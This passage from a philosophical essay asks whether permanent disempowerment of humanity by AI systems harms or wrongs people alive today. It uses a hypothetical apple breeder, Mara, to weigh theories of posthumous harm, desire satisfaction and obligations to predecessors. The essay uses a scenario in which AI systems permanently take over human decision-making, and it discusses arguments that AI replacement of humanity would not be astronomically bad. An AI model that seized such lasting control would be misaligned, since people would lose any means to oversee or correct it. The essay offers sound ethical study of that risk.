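So far, nobody in case C has been able to continue the orchard, but a gentler version is possible. Suppose the rulers let a man who enjoys breeding apples run the trial plots as he likes. Mara then has a human successor, but neither he nor any other human can decide whether the valley remains an orchard or whether anyone else plants his trees. Mara loses something by this, but perhaps no more than she would if her successor had a difficult landlord. How much she loses in case C therefore depends on how much freedom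 the rulers allow, which the definition of permanent disempowerment doesn't specify.

Who makes the decisions also matters more than who does the work. In case A, Mara's successors might hand the selection over to a machine because it did the job better and they wanted to do something else. She might have regretted this, but the orchard was theirs to run, and they could take the selection back. In case C, the same machine might run the same plots and produce the same fruit, but nobody could tell it to stop.

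A critic could say that this difference is too slight to matter to a dead woman, since the same people eat the same apples from the same trees. The critic is right if Mara only wanted people to have good fruit. She can object only if she was also training successors and organising the work so that they could take it further in their own directions. If she would have been equally happy to leave the seedlings to a machine, case C takes nothing from her. Later people may be perfectly content in case C, and whether that defeats her objection depends on how much say the living can claim over later generations.

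### Could AI systems be heirs?

So far the successors who matter have been human. If AI systems could be heirs in the full sense, the machines running Mara's orchard might be the successors she hoped for.

Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that machines could be our heirs. He accepts that our lives get much of their meaning from later generations, but he counts human-like beings among those generations. People in the infertility scenario would despair over the absence of strangers, so he concludes that biological parenthood isn't what connects us to the future. He thinks we need beings who live roughly as we do, who think and perceive in similar ways, have similar values and projects, and are willing to preserve and build on our knowledge, art and traditions. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds himself a daughter. Danaher stresses that his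 argument is about how such beings would make the lives of people alive now more meaningful.

He also thinks artificial heirs might be better than biological ones. They wouldn't get our diseases, could work without tiring, and could travel to other stars, so our projects might outlast the Earth. But he thinks their abilities should be within the human range or only slightly beyond it, because beings very different from us might stop caring about our projects. He doesn't want them to replace human children, and he accepts that smarter-than-human robots might threaten humanity, which he treats as a reason to proceed carefully. The heirs he has in mind would live alongside people, so he isn't defending case C.

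Danaher reruns the doomsday scenario to show that people could care as much about artificial heirs as about human ones. In his version, the next generation consists entirely of androids like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus wipes them out thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause about as much despair as the original. He may be right, but his version has the same flaw as the original, because the mass death of persons is horrifying whether or not they were carrying on our projects. A better test would have the androids live out their time and build no successors, and it is less obvious how much people would mind that.

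Artificial heirs might not be conscious. Danaher replies that we infer other people's consciousness only from their behavior, and that we should treat machines the same way. But we also know that other people have brains like ours, and a machine built to act like a human may do so whether or not it feels anything.

These heirs' advantages would also make some of the work they inherit pointless. They would have no use for a cancer treatment if they never got ill, and may have no use for Mara's apples if they never felt hungry. They might finish the orchard out of scientific interest or respect for her, but that would not fulfill her hope that people would enjoy the fruit. The work of composers and historians would keep more of its purpose, since Danaher's heirs could listen to the music and add to the history.

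Other writers ask how bad it would be overall if AI systems replaced us. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2026) responds to Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would rule out more than 10^23 future lives. Barnett thinks this makes sense for an asteroid that wiped out intelligent life, but argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build their own civilisation, which might spread through space. Barnett therefore concludes that replacement would be "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical one.

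He concludes that we should weigh the risk of extinction against the lives that faster progress could save. He would accept a one-year delay in AI development if it cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom better medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

The claim that replacement wouldn't be astronomically bad depends on the AI civilisation being worth about as much as ours. If it were worth even slightly less, the difference would add up to an enormous loss over 10^23 lives. One common reason for expecting it to be worth less is that AI systems wouldn't be conscious. Barnett rejects this reason because he sees no justification for thinking that only biological beings can have minds that matter. He also says that anyone who wants to delay AI has to show that the delay would permanently change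 the far future, not just postpone the handover.

Even if he is right about all this, the disaster he describes consists of the deaths of people now alive. Nobody is killed in Case C, and if AI systems replaced humanity in 2200, hardly anyone now alive would still be living. So by his accounting, people alive today would lose almost nothing. If Mara has a stake in what happens after her death, this accounting omits it. Including that stake wouldn't make replacement an astronomical disaster, since the loss would still fall on the same eight billion people, but they would have more to lose than their lives.

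Some of the disagreement about successors comes from different definitions of "humanity". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from AI, notes that Ord's "humanity" includes new kinds of moral agent. On this definition, AI systems that could understand and act on moral reasons might count as part of humanity, so humanity's potential could survive even if no human beings did. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the future of humanity as everything that grows out of present human civilisation. In the distant future this may include few or no biological humans, but it excludes sufficiently alien AI systems unless those within that future would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it.

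We can't tell from either definition whether a living person's stake is met. A wise and just machine civilisation might satisfy Ord's definition but have no interest in anything humans had made, which would leave Mara without successors. To meet her stake, AI systems would have to understand what she was trying to do, see some value in it, and be able to continue, change or abandon it for reasons of their own. A machine that follows an instruction to breed sweeter apples doesn't qualify, but a system might if it learned the craft from human breeders, had its own opinions about the fruit and could decide to try pears.

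Scheffler would probably say even this wasn't quite enough, because he thinks people care about human survival for its own sake, while Danaher would say it was enough. Altshuler cares most about continuity with our culture. He discusses Johnston's question of whether people would give up their "tribe" to guarantee humanity a few more generations, and he thinks our lives would be meaningless if future humans had no connection to our culture and no interest in our projects. He acknowledges that nationalists make similar claims about immigration, but replies that cultures usually merge, so people can still make things for newcomers to use and build on.

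But continuity can't be enough either. In the gradual scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each year might be much like the one before, and people could still end up with no influence. The merging of cultures is acceptable because people on both sides help decide the result.

How well AI heirs could satisfy people alive today also depends on what each person was working for. If the machines in case C were the kind of heirs Mara needs, she might have no complaint about her orchard. The suffragist would still have a complaint, because she wanted women themselves to govern, and machines can't govern in women's place even if they share her values.

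## Can events after death harm or wrong a person?

In case C, people lose their influence ten years after Mara's death. Even if she did want later breeders to run the orchard by their own judgement, and nobody in C can, she may have no complaint, because it is unclear whether anything can harm or wrong a person who has already died. Heathwood (2025) surveys the debate in *Posthumous Harm* and has the impression that most people think nothing can.

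Three things make it hard to see how C could harm her.

- She no longer exists, so there is nobody for the harm to happen to. Franchitti, in *I Owe It to Her*, quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who asked how anyone could wrong "so much dust".
- She experiences nothing. C adds no pain to her life and takes no pleasure out of it.
- There seems to be no time at which C harms her. While she is alive it hasn't happened, and when it happens she isn't there.

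The argument goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who used it to argue that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) restates it as the claim that an event can harm someone only if there is a victim, a harm and a time when the harm occurs. If C harms Mara after her death, there is a time but no victim. If it harms her while she is alive, the effect would come before its cause.

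An event can harm someone who doesn't exist when it occurs. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later. But the waste is still there when Jules is born, whereas nothing that happens in C can causally affect Mara's earlier life.

### The living person as the victim

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg first tried to solve the problem by treating interests as the victims. In the 1970s he suggested that a person's interests can outlive her, and that events after her death harm those interests. He gave this up in his 1984 book *Harm to Others*, because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". He took over a simpler view from Pitcher, who published it the same year. As Hauskeller (2017) explains it, the victim is the living person, whom Pitcher calls the ante-mortem person, and not the dead one. In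 Mara's case the reasoning runs like this:

1. While she is alive, Mara has an interest in later breeders carrying on the orchard by their own decisions.
2. Ten years after her death, AI systems take over those decisions for good.
3. This makes it true of Mara at 60 that her interest is going to fail.
4. It is bad for a person to have an interest that is going to fail, even if she never finds out.
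5. So the loss in C is bad for the living Mara.

The third step doesn't involve backward causation, though it looks as if it does. Pitcher used Ronald Reagan, then president, to show this. If the world blows up during the next presidency, Reagan is already the second-to-last president while in office, although nobody can know it yet. The explosion makes that description true without changing anything about him at the time. In the same way, the takeover in C doesn't disturb Mara among her trees. She wants something about the future, and whether she gets it depends on what the future is like.

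Even if it was true all along that Mara's interest would fail, it doesn't follow that nobody could have prevented it. The truth about Mara depends on what people later do, so if they had acted differently, something else would have been true all along.

Joan Callahan objected that the view assigns blame too early. If a careless undertaker harms a man who died last week, and the harm falls in the man's lifetime, the undertaker would seem to be blameworthy before he had done anything. Heathwood cites Raymond Belliotti's answer that blame can begin with the act even if the harm is earlier. This answer seems sufficient, since we blame people for what they do, and the undertaker acted this week.

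Another critic, Walter Ott, imagines in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* that King Blight's policies in 1900 cause Mrs White's laundromat to fail in 2020. A defender of Pitcher wouldn't want to say that Blight thwarted her interests in 1900, because she had none yet. But if an interest has to exist before anything can thwart it, Ott argues, then so does the person who has it. A defender can accept this, because the person and the interest only have to exist when the harm occurs, not when the event responsible for it does. Mrs White and her interest both exist in 2020, and Mara and hers both exist at the time when, on Pitcher's view, she is harmed.

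The Reagan example shows that later events can make new descriptions of a person true. It leaves open whether they can make her life go worse, since being the second-to-last president isn't bad for Reagan. The fourth step is that they can, and most of the serious criticism targets it.

### Is her life any worse?

Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that interests need a bearer. This was an objection to Feinberg's earlier view, on which interests survive by themselves. It doesn't apply to Feinberg's later view, which gives every interest a living bearer. But Partridge also argued that once someone has died, nothing can change any moment of her life, so she has nothing more to gain or lose. That objection applies to both views.

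Other critics say much the same. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, quotes James Stacey Taylor's claim that thwarting people's interests after they die doesn't affect their lives. Christopher Belshaw thinks that harm involves making a person's internal condition worse than it was or would have been. He imagines an author who spends years on a book that flops after her death. It might have been a great success, but "either way, your experience is the same".

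Belshaw's best point comes in an argument with Steven Luper about medical research. Luper says that if someone has worked for years to find a cure for lung cancer within a decade, it is good for her if the cure arrives in that time, even if she has died. Belshaw accepts that she has an interest in the cure, in the sense that she wants it and works for it, but denies that it is *in her interests*, in the sense of making her better off. People do confuse the two, and the confusion would make Mara's case look easier than it is. Mara obviously has an interest in the orchard's future, but it still has to be shown whether that future makes her better or worse off.

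Scarre, who defends Pitcher and Feinberg, replies that Belshaw assumes only experience can make someone better off. Someone who thinks that success matters in itself has no reason to accept this. The same disagreement lies behind Taylor's reply to the Reagan example. According to Heathwood, Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier statements true, but wants proof that this is just as unproblematic when the statement is about harm. Heathwood answers that if having a desire that will be frustrated is bad for you, there is no further puzzle about time. He is right, but a critic will deny that a frustrated desire is bad for someone who never notices, so the remaining dispute is about what makes a life go well.

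The main argument on Mara's side starts from harms that living people don't feel. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out or suffers for it. Many people think his life is worse than he believes. If so, a harm doesn't need to be felt, and Mara's lack of experience is no objection. David Boonin defends harm after death this way in his 2019 book *Dead Wrong*, and explains both unfelt harm during life and harm after death by the frustration of the person's desires. Jeff McMahan, whom Bowen (2022) quotes in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, finds it hard to believe that it matters whether someone's life's work collapses shortly before or shortly after she is killed.

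Barbara Baum Levenbook argues, without appealing to desires, that degradation is bad for a person in itself. Her example is the sexual abuse of a woman in a coma, who feels nothing. She thinks that abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is in the same way. Her argument is persuasive about corpses, but it gives little reason to think C is bad for Mara, since C may not degrade her. Nobody insults her or misuses her body, and the machines might commemorate her.

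Partridge saw no logical difference between events after a person's death and events that a living person never feels, so he denied that secret slander harms its victim if it really has no effect on her. He admitted that this is hard to accept and offered two explanations. We struggle to imagine a slander that never affects its victim, even through a cold look or a lost job, and because we know about the slander, we find it difficult to see things as she does. He still thought the slander was wrong, but for other reasons. His position is consistent, but it has the serious drawback of implying that a man whose wife and friends have despised him for forty years is no worse off than one whom they loved, provided that they acted well enough.

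### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about what makes a person's life go well for her. On an experience theory, only the quality of her experiences matters, which in the most common version depends on pleasure and pain. On a desire theory, her life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows she has got it. On an objective list theory, things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for her in themselves, not just because she enjoys or wants them.

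The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard way of measuring harm that works with any of these theories. It starts with the value of the person's whole life as it actually went and subtracts the value it would have had if the event hadn't happened. If the result is negative, the event was bad for her. Suppose Mara's life would have been worth 300 without the loss in C. On an experience theory it is still worth 300, because C changes none of her experiences, so the result is zero. On a desire theory, if the failure of her hopes for the orchard takes away 20, the result is 280 − 300 = −20. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can measure lives so exactly.

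Because this way of measuring compares whole lives, it also makes the question of timing less pressing. An event can be bad for Mara even if there is no day on which she is worse off, just as death can be bad for someone by making her life shorter than it would have been.

However, the comparison limits the losses Mara can blame on C. Suppose that in case A her successors would have lost interest and torn out the trees. Then she would never have had a finished orchard, so C doesn't deprive her of one. It deprives her only of the other thing she wanted, which was for people to be the ones to decide.

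Some versions of each theory don't give the expected answer. In an earlier paper that Bowen quotes, Heathwood counted a desire as satisfied only if the person is aware that it is, so events after death could not satisfy a desire. Some desire theorists also exclude wishes that have too little to do with the person's own life, which may include Mara's wishes about people she will never meet. Conversely, the philosopher Fred Feldman has described an experience theory on which a pleasure is worth more if the thing that pleases you is true. On that view, C could make Mara's life worse, because she took pleasure in a false thought about her successors.

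On an objective list theory, the answer depends on what is on the list. If knowledge is a good and false belief an evil, Mara suffers a tiny loss, because she wrongly believed that people would go on running the orchard. But nobody would say that this was what dismayed her. Achievement fits her case better. She did the early part of a project, and the people she meant to do the rest never will. C would spoil only part of the achievement, since her own work still stands.

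Scarre thinks most people's judgements draw on more than one of these theories, and he illustrates this with two examples. King Priam of Troy lived to see his city fall. Suppose he had instead died contented while the Greek fleet was still at sea. It seems wrong to say that all would then have been well with him, when everything he had built was about to burn. But Scarre also imagines a painter, Vin Gough, who dies poor and miserable, convinced that he has failed, and becomes famous years later. It sounds strained to say that his fame made his wretched life any better.

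Scarre explains the difference by what mattered most in each life. Priam cared about a city that would last, while the painter's life stands out for its misery. If Priam had wanted only comfort until his last day, the fall of Troy after his death would have been no loss to him. If the painter had been cheerfully working for posterity, its admiration would have been good for him. This approach seems sensible for Mara too. She loses nothing in C if she bred apples for the salary, but she may lose a good deal if she planned thirty years of work around her successors.

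Scarre also suggests that Troy's fall would matter less to Priam if it came a century later, because he probably cared less about a time so far off. A poet who longed for immortal fame might care more about the distant future than the near one. Mara planned for three generations, so a loss after ten years falls well within the period she cared about.

### Desires she no longer has

Desire theories face a further problem, because people have no desires once they are dead. Richard Brandt gave the example of his six-year-old son, who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants to when he turns fifty, few people would think he should ride it because he wanted to at six. Past desires don't seem to count, and all of Mara's desires are past by the time C arrives.

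One answer is that most desires are conditional. The boy wants the ride only if he still wants it at fifty, but no one's wish for a decent burial depends on still having that wish when dead. Heathwood points out, though, that a stubborn six-year-old might want the ride no matter what, and it would still be silly to insist that he take it at fifty. Luper looks instead at how a desire ends. If someone gives up a desire willingly, leaving it unfulfilled can't harm her, but death takes desires away from people who would have kept them. Luper's view seems right about Mara, who never stopped wanting the orchard to continue. It also avoids a difficulty that Heathwood raises for the simpler view that only a change of mind cancels a desire. On that view, a boy who lost the wish through a blow to the head should still have his ride. Luper counts a change as willing unless the person does or would oppose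 it, so the answer depends on whether the boy minds, or would mind, having lost the wish.

Another answer is that ignoring a past desire does harm, but we can reasonably disregard that harm because it is in the past, just as people care less about pain that is already over. Heathwood notes that this answer could be of little use to those who argue that the dead can be harmed, since the harm would be real but would give nobody a reason to do anything.

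But many of the people with interests at stake in permanent disempowerment are still alive. If Mara is 60 when engineers release the systems that lead to C, she still has her desire and the harm to her isn't over. Even Partridge allows that a living person has an interest in what happens after her death, though he says the interest dies with her. He would still deny that frustrating it harms her, because doing so changes nothing in her life. But the claim that past desires give no one a reason to act doesn't apply to people who act while she still has the desire.

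### Breaking a promise to the dead

It may be easier to show that someone wrongs Mara than that he harms her. Suppose a dying man makes his sister promise to keep the family shop open for his sons. She forgets and sells the shop within a month, and the sale happens to leave the sons much better off. He cared most about his sons, so she has probably not harmed him, at least on balance. Many people would still say that she wronged him by breaking her promise.

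Partridge and others accept that people can wrong the dead without harming them. Pitcher begins with wrongs to the dead, then argues that the dead can also be harmed. Heathwood lists several explanations of how someone could wrong a dead person without harming him. They may violate his rights, use his property without his consent, or simply go against his wishes.

The problem of the missing victim also applies to wrongs, however. If a person has to exist at the time of an event to be harmed by it, she may also have to exist then to be wronged by it. Taylor therefore says that there can be wrongdoing *about* the dead that doesn't wrong them. On this view, the sister did something wrong that concerned her brother, but he isn't its victim. Scarre thinks that this misses something, and that the only good solution is the one he accepts for harm, on which the victim is the brother when he was alive.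 This is particularly plausible for a promise, because she made it to him while he was alive and he relied on it until he died.

A promise has to come from somebody, though. If the institute that employed Mara promised her that trained breeders would inherit the orchard, and then handed it to the machines, she has a complaint against the institute, but an AI company that has never heard of her has promised her nothing. Partridge's own account of our duties to the dead covers a little more. He bases them on a kind of social contract, in which the living respect the wishes of the dead so that everyone can make wills and plans, confident that others will respect theirs. But this mostly protects wills, contracts and reputations, and no such practice yet protects people's hopes about who will run civilisation.

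### Can the dead have rights?

Bowen argues that the dead can have rights, which would give Mara a complaint against people who had promised her nothing. He starts from the interest theory of rights. In the version he prefers for moral rights, a person has a right when her interests are weighty enough to put someone else under a duty to her. Anyone who breaks that duty wrongs her. There could also be duties about the dead that are owed only to their families, or to no one, and breaking those would not wrong the dead.

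If the desire theory or an objective list theory is correct, how well a person's life goes can depend on events after her death. Her friendships and her life's work can turn out well or badly after she dies, just as they can while she is alive and unaware of it. On these theories, the dead have interests for much the same reason that the living do, and on the interest theory of rights, anyone with the relevant kind of interests could hold a right.

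Bowen prefers this to an argument by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who bases the dead's rights on their continuing presence in the lives of others. On Kramer's view, Shakespeare would keep his rights far longer than an ordinary person, and someone who died with no friends or family might have none. This would be especially awkward in case C, where Mara's standing would depend on whether anyone in a world of machines still thought about her.

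He also says that people who deny that the dead have interests should be able to explain why death is bad for the person who dies, and why things can be bad for someone without affecting her experience. Cécile Fabre tries to explain both while holding that an event harms a person only if it makes her experience worse at the time. Death does this, she says, by preventing future experiences, and a secret betrayal does it by making a person's experience of his life untrue. So Jill harms Jack if she betrays him while he is alive, but not if she does so after his death, because he no longer has any experience that the betrayal could make untrue.

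Bowen finds her treatment of death unprincipled, since a man who dies doesn't experience anything worse. His reply about betrayal is better. If Jack's only problem were a false belief, telling him the truth would fix it. But he would still have lost the friendship he thought he had. Likewise, if someone told Mara that C was coming, she would no longer be deceived, but she would be no closer to having successors.

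Unlike the deathbed promise, the argument relies on the desire theory or an objective list theory, so a person who believes that only experience matters has no reason to accept it. Someone who agrees with Belshaw about the unsuccessful book will say that Mara has no interest in C to protect. The argument also shows only that she could have a right, not that her interest in the orchard is weighty enough to put AI developers under a duty.

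### If nothing after death can harm her

Suppose Belshaw and Taylor are right, and C takes nothing from Mara. She could still complain about risks that other people imposed on her while she was alive. If a drunk driver narrowly misses her, most people would say he has wronged her, even though she is unhurt. People who build systems that could permanently disempower humanity don't know when that might happen. In case C it happens ten years after Mara's death, but when she was 60, for all they knew, it might have happened the following year, while she still had influence to lose.

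This complaint covers only the risk within her lifetime. If there is a 5 per cent chance of disempowerment before her death and a 40 per cent chance after it, only the 5 per cent counts, because on this view the rest isn't a risk of harm to her. So the complaint is weak for a woman of 90 and much stronger for a newborn. It is an objection to losing her own control, not to the fate of her successors.

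Mara could also complain if she found out. She might lie awake over it, or decide there was no point in crossing any more trees, and those losses would fall within her life whatever happens after it. Epicurus thought it pointless to be pained by expecting something that won't hurt when it comes. But Mara may dread it without expecting it to hurt her, because the young breeders she trained will have to live with it, and it isn't irrational to fear for other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epicurus could probably accept that the distress itself is bad for her.

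How much Mara can object to then depends on how she reacts to the news. She might give up a programme she would have enjoyed running until she retired, which would give her something to object to, while a colleague who had the same hopes for the orchard but is untroubled by the news and goes back to work has nothing to object to.

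## Which hopes for descendants give a person a claim?

Even if events after death can harm people, most of what a person wants from the future gives her no claim on anybody. A claim is something she can hold others to, so she has a complaint if they ignore it. Mara wants later breeders to run the orchard, but she might also hope that her village keeps its brass band and that it snows at Christmas in 2090. If every such hope counted, people would constantly harm the dead without noticing. Mara needs to explain why her hope for the orchard supports a claim when her hope for snow doesn't.

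### The stranger and the parent

The best-known way of sorting such desires comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. He begins with the simplest desire theory, which holds that your life goes better whenever any of your desires comes true. Suppose you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never see him again, but he later recovers without your knowing. The theory implies that his recovery made your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory. The case is usually known as the stranger on the train because Parfit's earlier version involved a train, as Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*.

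The problem with the simple theory is that your desire was about the stranger's life, not your own. The problem is not that you never hear the news, since a deception you never discover may still make your life worse. Parfit therefore turns to the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

Someone might try to get around this limit by wanting her life to be one in which all her desires come true. Parfit answers that this isn't really a desire about her life. If he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing real has happened to Confucius. This is awkward for Mara, because Pitcher's example about Reagan relied on the same sort of change. C makes it true that she bred trees in a valley that machines later ran, but that alone doesn't make her life worse. She needs a closer connection between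 what she wanted and how she lived.

Parfit shows what might count as a closer connection by imagining an exile who can't communicate with his children but wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowing, a Success Theorist should say that this isn't bad for him, however bad it is for the child. But suppose he had tried to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. Partly because of his mistakes, the education makes one of them unemployable, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. His strong desire to be a successful parent is about his own life, so its failure makes his life worse even though he never learns of it.

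Parfit thinks it makes no difference if the children's lives go wrong only after the exile has died. If asked, the exile would have said he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent. He already had no way of finding out, and his death only ensures that he never will. Anyone who accepts that the exile's failure is bad for him while he is alive has strong reason to agree with Parfit, but this argument has less force for someone who thinks that only experience matters.

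Mara's situation falls between the exile's two cases. She was a good breeder, and the loss in C, like the avalanche, comes from outside and doesn't change that. But she did more than wish the orchard well. The closest match would be a parent who did everything right but whose children still fared badly, and Parfit doesn't discuss that case.

A critic could say that such a parent succeeded as a parent, so his children's misfortunes aren't failures of his. That sounds right for parents but less so for projects. If lightning burned down the orchard while Mara was alive, nobody would blame her, but she could truthfully say that her life's work had failed. By Parfit's reasoning, it can fail through bad luck in the same way after her death. The difference seems to be that someone can be a good parent whatever becomes of her children, but nobody succeeds in starting a three-generation programme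 unless later generations can take it up. For a Success Theorist, then, whether Mara succeeded depends on what she was trying to do. If she wanted to breed good seedlings, she succeeded, but if she wanted to start something that other people would take further, she fails in C.

Mara can't create a claim just by describing her aim more ambitiously. Otherwise, the exile could say that he had been trying to raise children who lived to ninety. Her actions have to support the description. She trained younger breeders and made crosses whose fruit she would never taste, and much of this makes sense only if she meant others to continue her work.

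Parfit also has a reason for ignoring strong but passing desires. He imagines a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but leaves you with an intense desire for another dose every morning, which you can always satisfy. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that turning you into an addict benefits you, because you would have a long series of strong desires, all fulfilled. He finds it more plausible to count only preferences about your whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this version, Mara's preference about what her working life should amount to would count, but a sudden longing for snow wouldn't, however intense.

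Heathwood doubts that Parfit's Success Theory excludes the right desires. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want most things in their own lives, and a win seems good for them, even though the desire is about the team. If it is, the theory excludes too much. The example is less persuasive for a fan who dies before the match, though, because we naturally picture a fan who learns the result.

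Heathwood also describes a different limit, which Mark Overvold proposed in 1980. Overvold counted a desire only if what the person wanted couldn't be the case at a given time unless the person existed then. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but also every hope about what happens after one's death, including all of Mara's. Overvold wanted that result. Someone persuaded by the exile example has no reason to want it, because under Overvold's limit death makes exactly the kind of difference that Parfit argued it can't make. Still, Heathwood says the problem of desires about remote things has no generally accepted solution, so a claim that depends on this part of Parfit's argument is uncertain.

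### Aunt Mabel's funeral

Even a sound argument that C harms Mara wouldn't show that anyone owed her anything. In "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity", the Australian philosopher Janna Thompson tries to explain what people owe their predecessors without relying on harm. The University of Notre Dame provides long extracts from the chapter.

Thompson begins with what she calls lifetime-transcending interests. She defines an interest as something a person values that gives a point to a cluster of desires, hopes and intentions. It is lifetime-transcending if it concerns things that existed before the person's lifetime or could exist after it. Examples include concern about how one's grandchildren will fare and an interest in one's ancestors or the history of one's country. Because of such interests, people write wills, agree to donate their organs and begin projects that may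 produce results only after they die. Thompson admits that there is no definite boundary between these interests and others, since a mother who worries about her children's future may live to see it, or even outlive them.

This definition is much wider than Parfit's limit. It includes an interest in a war that ended centuries ago, and it would include an interest in the snow if Mara really cared about it. We can't tell from the definition alone which interests give rise to claims. To decide that, Thompson asks what members of a lasting community can fairly demand of one another.

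Her example is Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian who wants a Christian burial with all her organs intact. Mabel's only surviving relative is an atheist who thinks survivors should donate any usable organs and cremate the rest without ceremony. Even if Mabel won't care once she is dead, he has reason to bury her as she asked. He also has wishes about his own body and thinks it reasonable to demand that his survivors respect them, so he has reason to support a practice in which survivors normally follow the wishes that people expressed about their bodies.

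His obligation comes from a practice he wants other people to follow in his own case, and it doesn't depend on sharing Mabel's religion or on whether cremation would harm her. Mabel can't return the favour, but somebody younger can do for him what he does for her. Thompson suggests that people can work out what they may demand of their successors by asking which of their predecessors' demands they would accept as legitimate.

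An atheist who didn't care what happened to his own corpse wouldn't have this reason. Thompson thinks the practice is supported by more than what people want, because it also enables others to lead meaningful lives. This is plausible, but it means the indifferent atheist buries Mabel out of concern for other people, not because he wants the same done for him.

Thompson calls the idea that the dead can be harmed "extremely problematic" and gives a different reason why slandering them is wrong. Someone who expected others to lie about her after her death couldn't pursue long-term aims with confidence or trust that anyone would appreciate her work, so she would find it harder to live a meaningful life. This reason is useful to Mara because even people who think that nothing after death can harm her could accept it.

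But if what matters is the confidence of the living, a secret plan to ignore Mara's wishes takes nothing from her, because she remains confident. To answer this objection, Thompson needs to say that breaking the practice is unfair whether or not anyone expects it. It seems reasonable to say that the atheist would be cheating if he secretly cremated Mabel while relying on his own survivors to respect his wishes.

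Thompson also says that protecting a dead woman's reputation doesn't require survivors to share her ideals or carry on her projects. Nobody may insist that her successors continue what she started, but a society should support people who want to pass their projects on to anyone interested in continuing them. This fits Mara's case well. Younger breeders who look at the orchard in case A and plant pears instead don't wrong her. She has a stronger objection if someone makes it impossible for anyone who wants the orchard to take it on.

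Thompson's view also gives people a more general reason to object to permanent disempowerment. She thinks past, present and future members of a community share a common good, which consists of the practice of making and honouring such demands and the institutions that support it. In case C, the rulers might bury people like Aunt Mabel exactly as they wished and look after the orchard too. But people would no longer have their own institutions for guaranteeing these things to one another, and would depend on the rulers' continued kindness.

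### Is a life without such hopes a poor one?

Thompson's argument assumes that lifetime-transcending interests are important enough for a society to protect. In *Why Care About the Future?*, Ernest Partridge (1981) defends something close to that assumption. He argues that people need what he calls self-transcendence, or identifying with communities, causes, places and ideals outside themselves and wanting these to flourish after they die. Partridge thinks someone who doesn't care how his successors live deserves pity as well as blame, because his own life is poorer for it.

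Three decades before Scheffler's asteroid example, Partridge asked readers to imagine astronomers discovering that the sun would explode in two hundred years. He expected most people to find this dreadful, although nobody they loved would be alive to suffer it. He also drew on psychological writing about alienation and narcissism, which describes self-absorbed people as empty and especially afraid of growing old. This is weak evidence, because people with a personality disorder may be unhappy for many other reasons. A harder case for Partridge is a rich, charming and healthy man who cares only about his own satisfaction and usually gets it. Partridge admits that he only suspects such a life would come to feel confining.

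Partridge also discusses a miser who loves money for its own sake and an art collector who keeps paintings in a vault just to possess them. Both care about something outside themselves, but Partridge says they aren't fully self-transcending because they want the money or the art to do well for the owner's sake, not its own. This describes them accurately, but they might still have satisfying lives, which would count against his claim.

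Thompson replies that even the collector and the miser have lifetime-transcending interests, though perverse ones they may not be aware of. The collector enjoys keeping a painting from the public only because people value it as part of their artistic heritage, and would have no reason to lock it away if they stopped. Misers gloat over money rather than brightly coloured string, so they need other people to go on treating money as valuable.

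Her reply shows that these men's pleasures depend on what other people value, but not clearly on anything that happens after their deaths. The collector needs people to want the painting while he gloats over it, and the miser needs his money to be good while he has it. If the painting and the money became worthless a year after the men died, they would have enjoyed themselves just as much. Thompson seems on safer ground when she says elsewhere that it would be rash to claim that no one could find life meaningful without such interests, although they are central for many people.

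Even if Partridge is right, he has shown only that people are better off having concerns that outlast them, not that they are worse off if the things they care about fail. Since he denies that events after death can harm anyone, he has to say that Mara had received everything her concern for the orchard could give her by the time she died. His argument gives a society good reason to let people form such hopes, but it doesn't by itself give Mara a claim on others to fulfil hers.

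### Love, work and sacrifice

That further reason might come from Mara's love for particular descendants, from her work in a project that spans generations, or from sacrifices she has made for future people. Many people have all three reasons, but the three don't support the same claim.

Partridge quotes the Australian philosopher John Passmore, who thought that loving something involves caring what happens to it after your death, much as Scheffler thinks valuing does. But caring what happens to someone doesn't give you a claim on anybody. The exile loves the child who dies in the avalanche, and Parfit still thinks the death isn't bad for the exile. If someone takes away a daughter's influence, she is the person he has wronged most directly. Love also covers only a few generations. Mara can love a grandchild she has met, but she can feel only goodwill towards a great-great-grandchild. And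 if she mainly wants the people she loves to be safe and happy, she gets that in case C.

Parenting is also a kind of work, and on the Success Theory it can go wrong after the parent dies. The theory applies most clearly to parents who helped to bring about C. An engineer who wanted his children to run their own society, but built the systems that prevent it, failed them through his own mistakes, so his life went worse. He can complain only about himself and his colleagues, though.

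Work on a long project gives a person a stake of her own in its future, even if she has no children, because what happens to the project affects what her efforts amounted to. This stake needn't shrink with time as love does, but it varies with how much of herself she put into the work. A student who picked apples in an orchard one summer may hope that it survives, but he can hardly say that his life's work depends on it.

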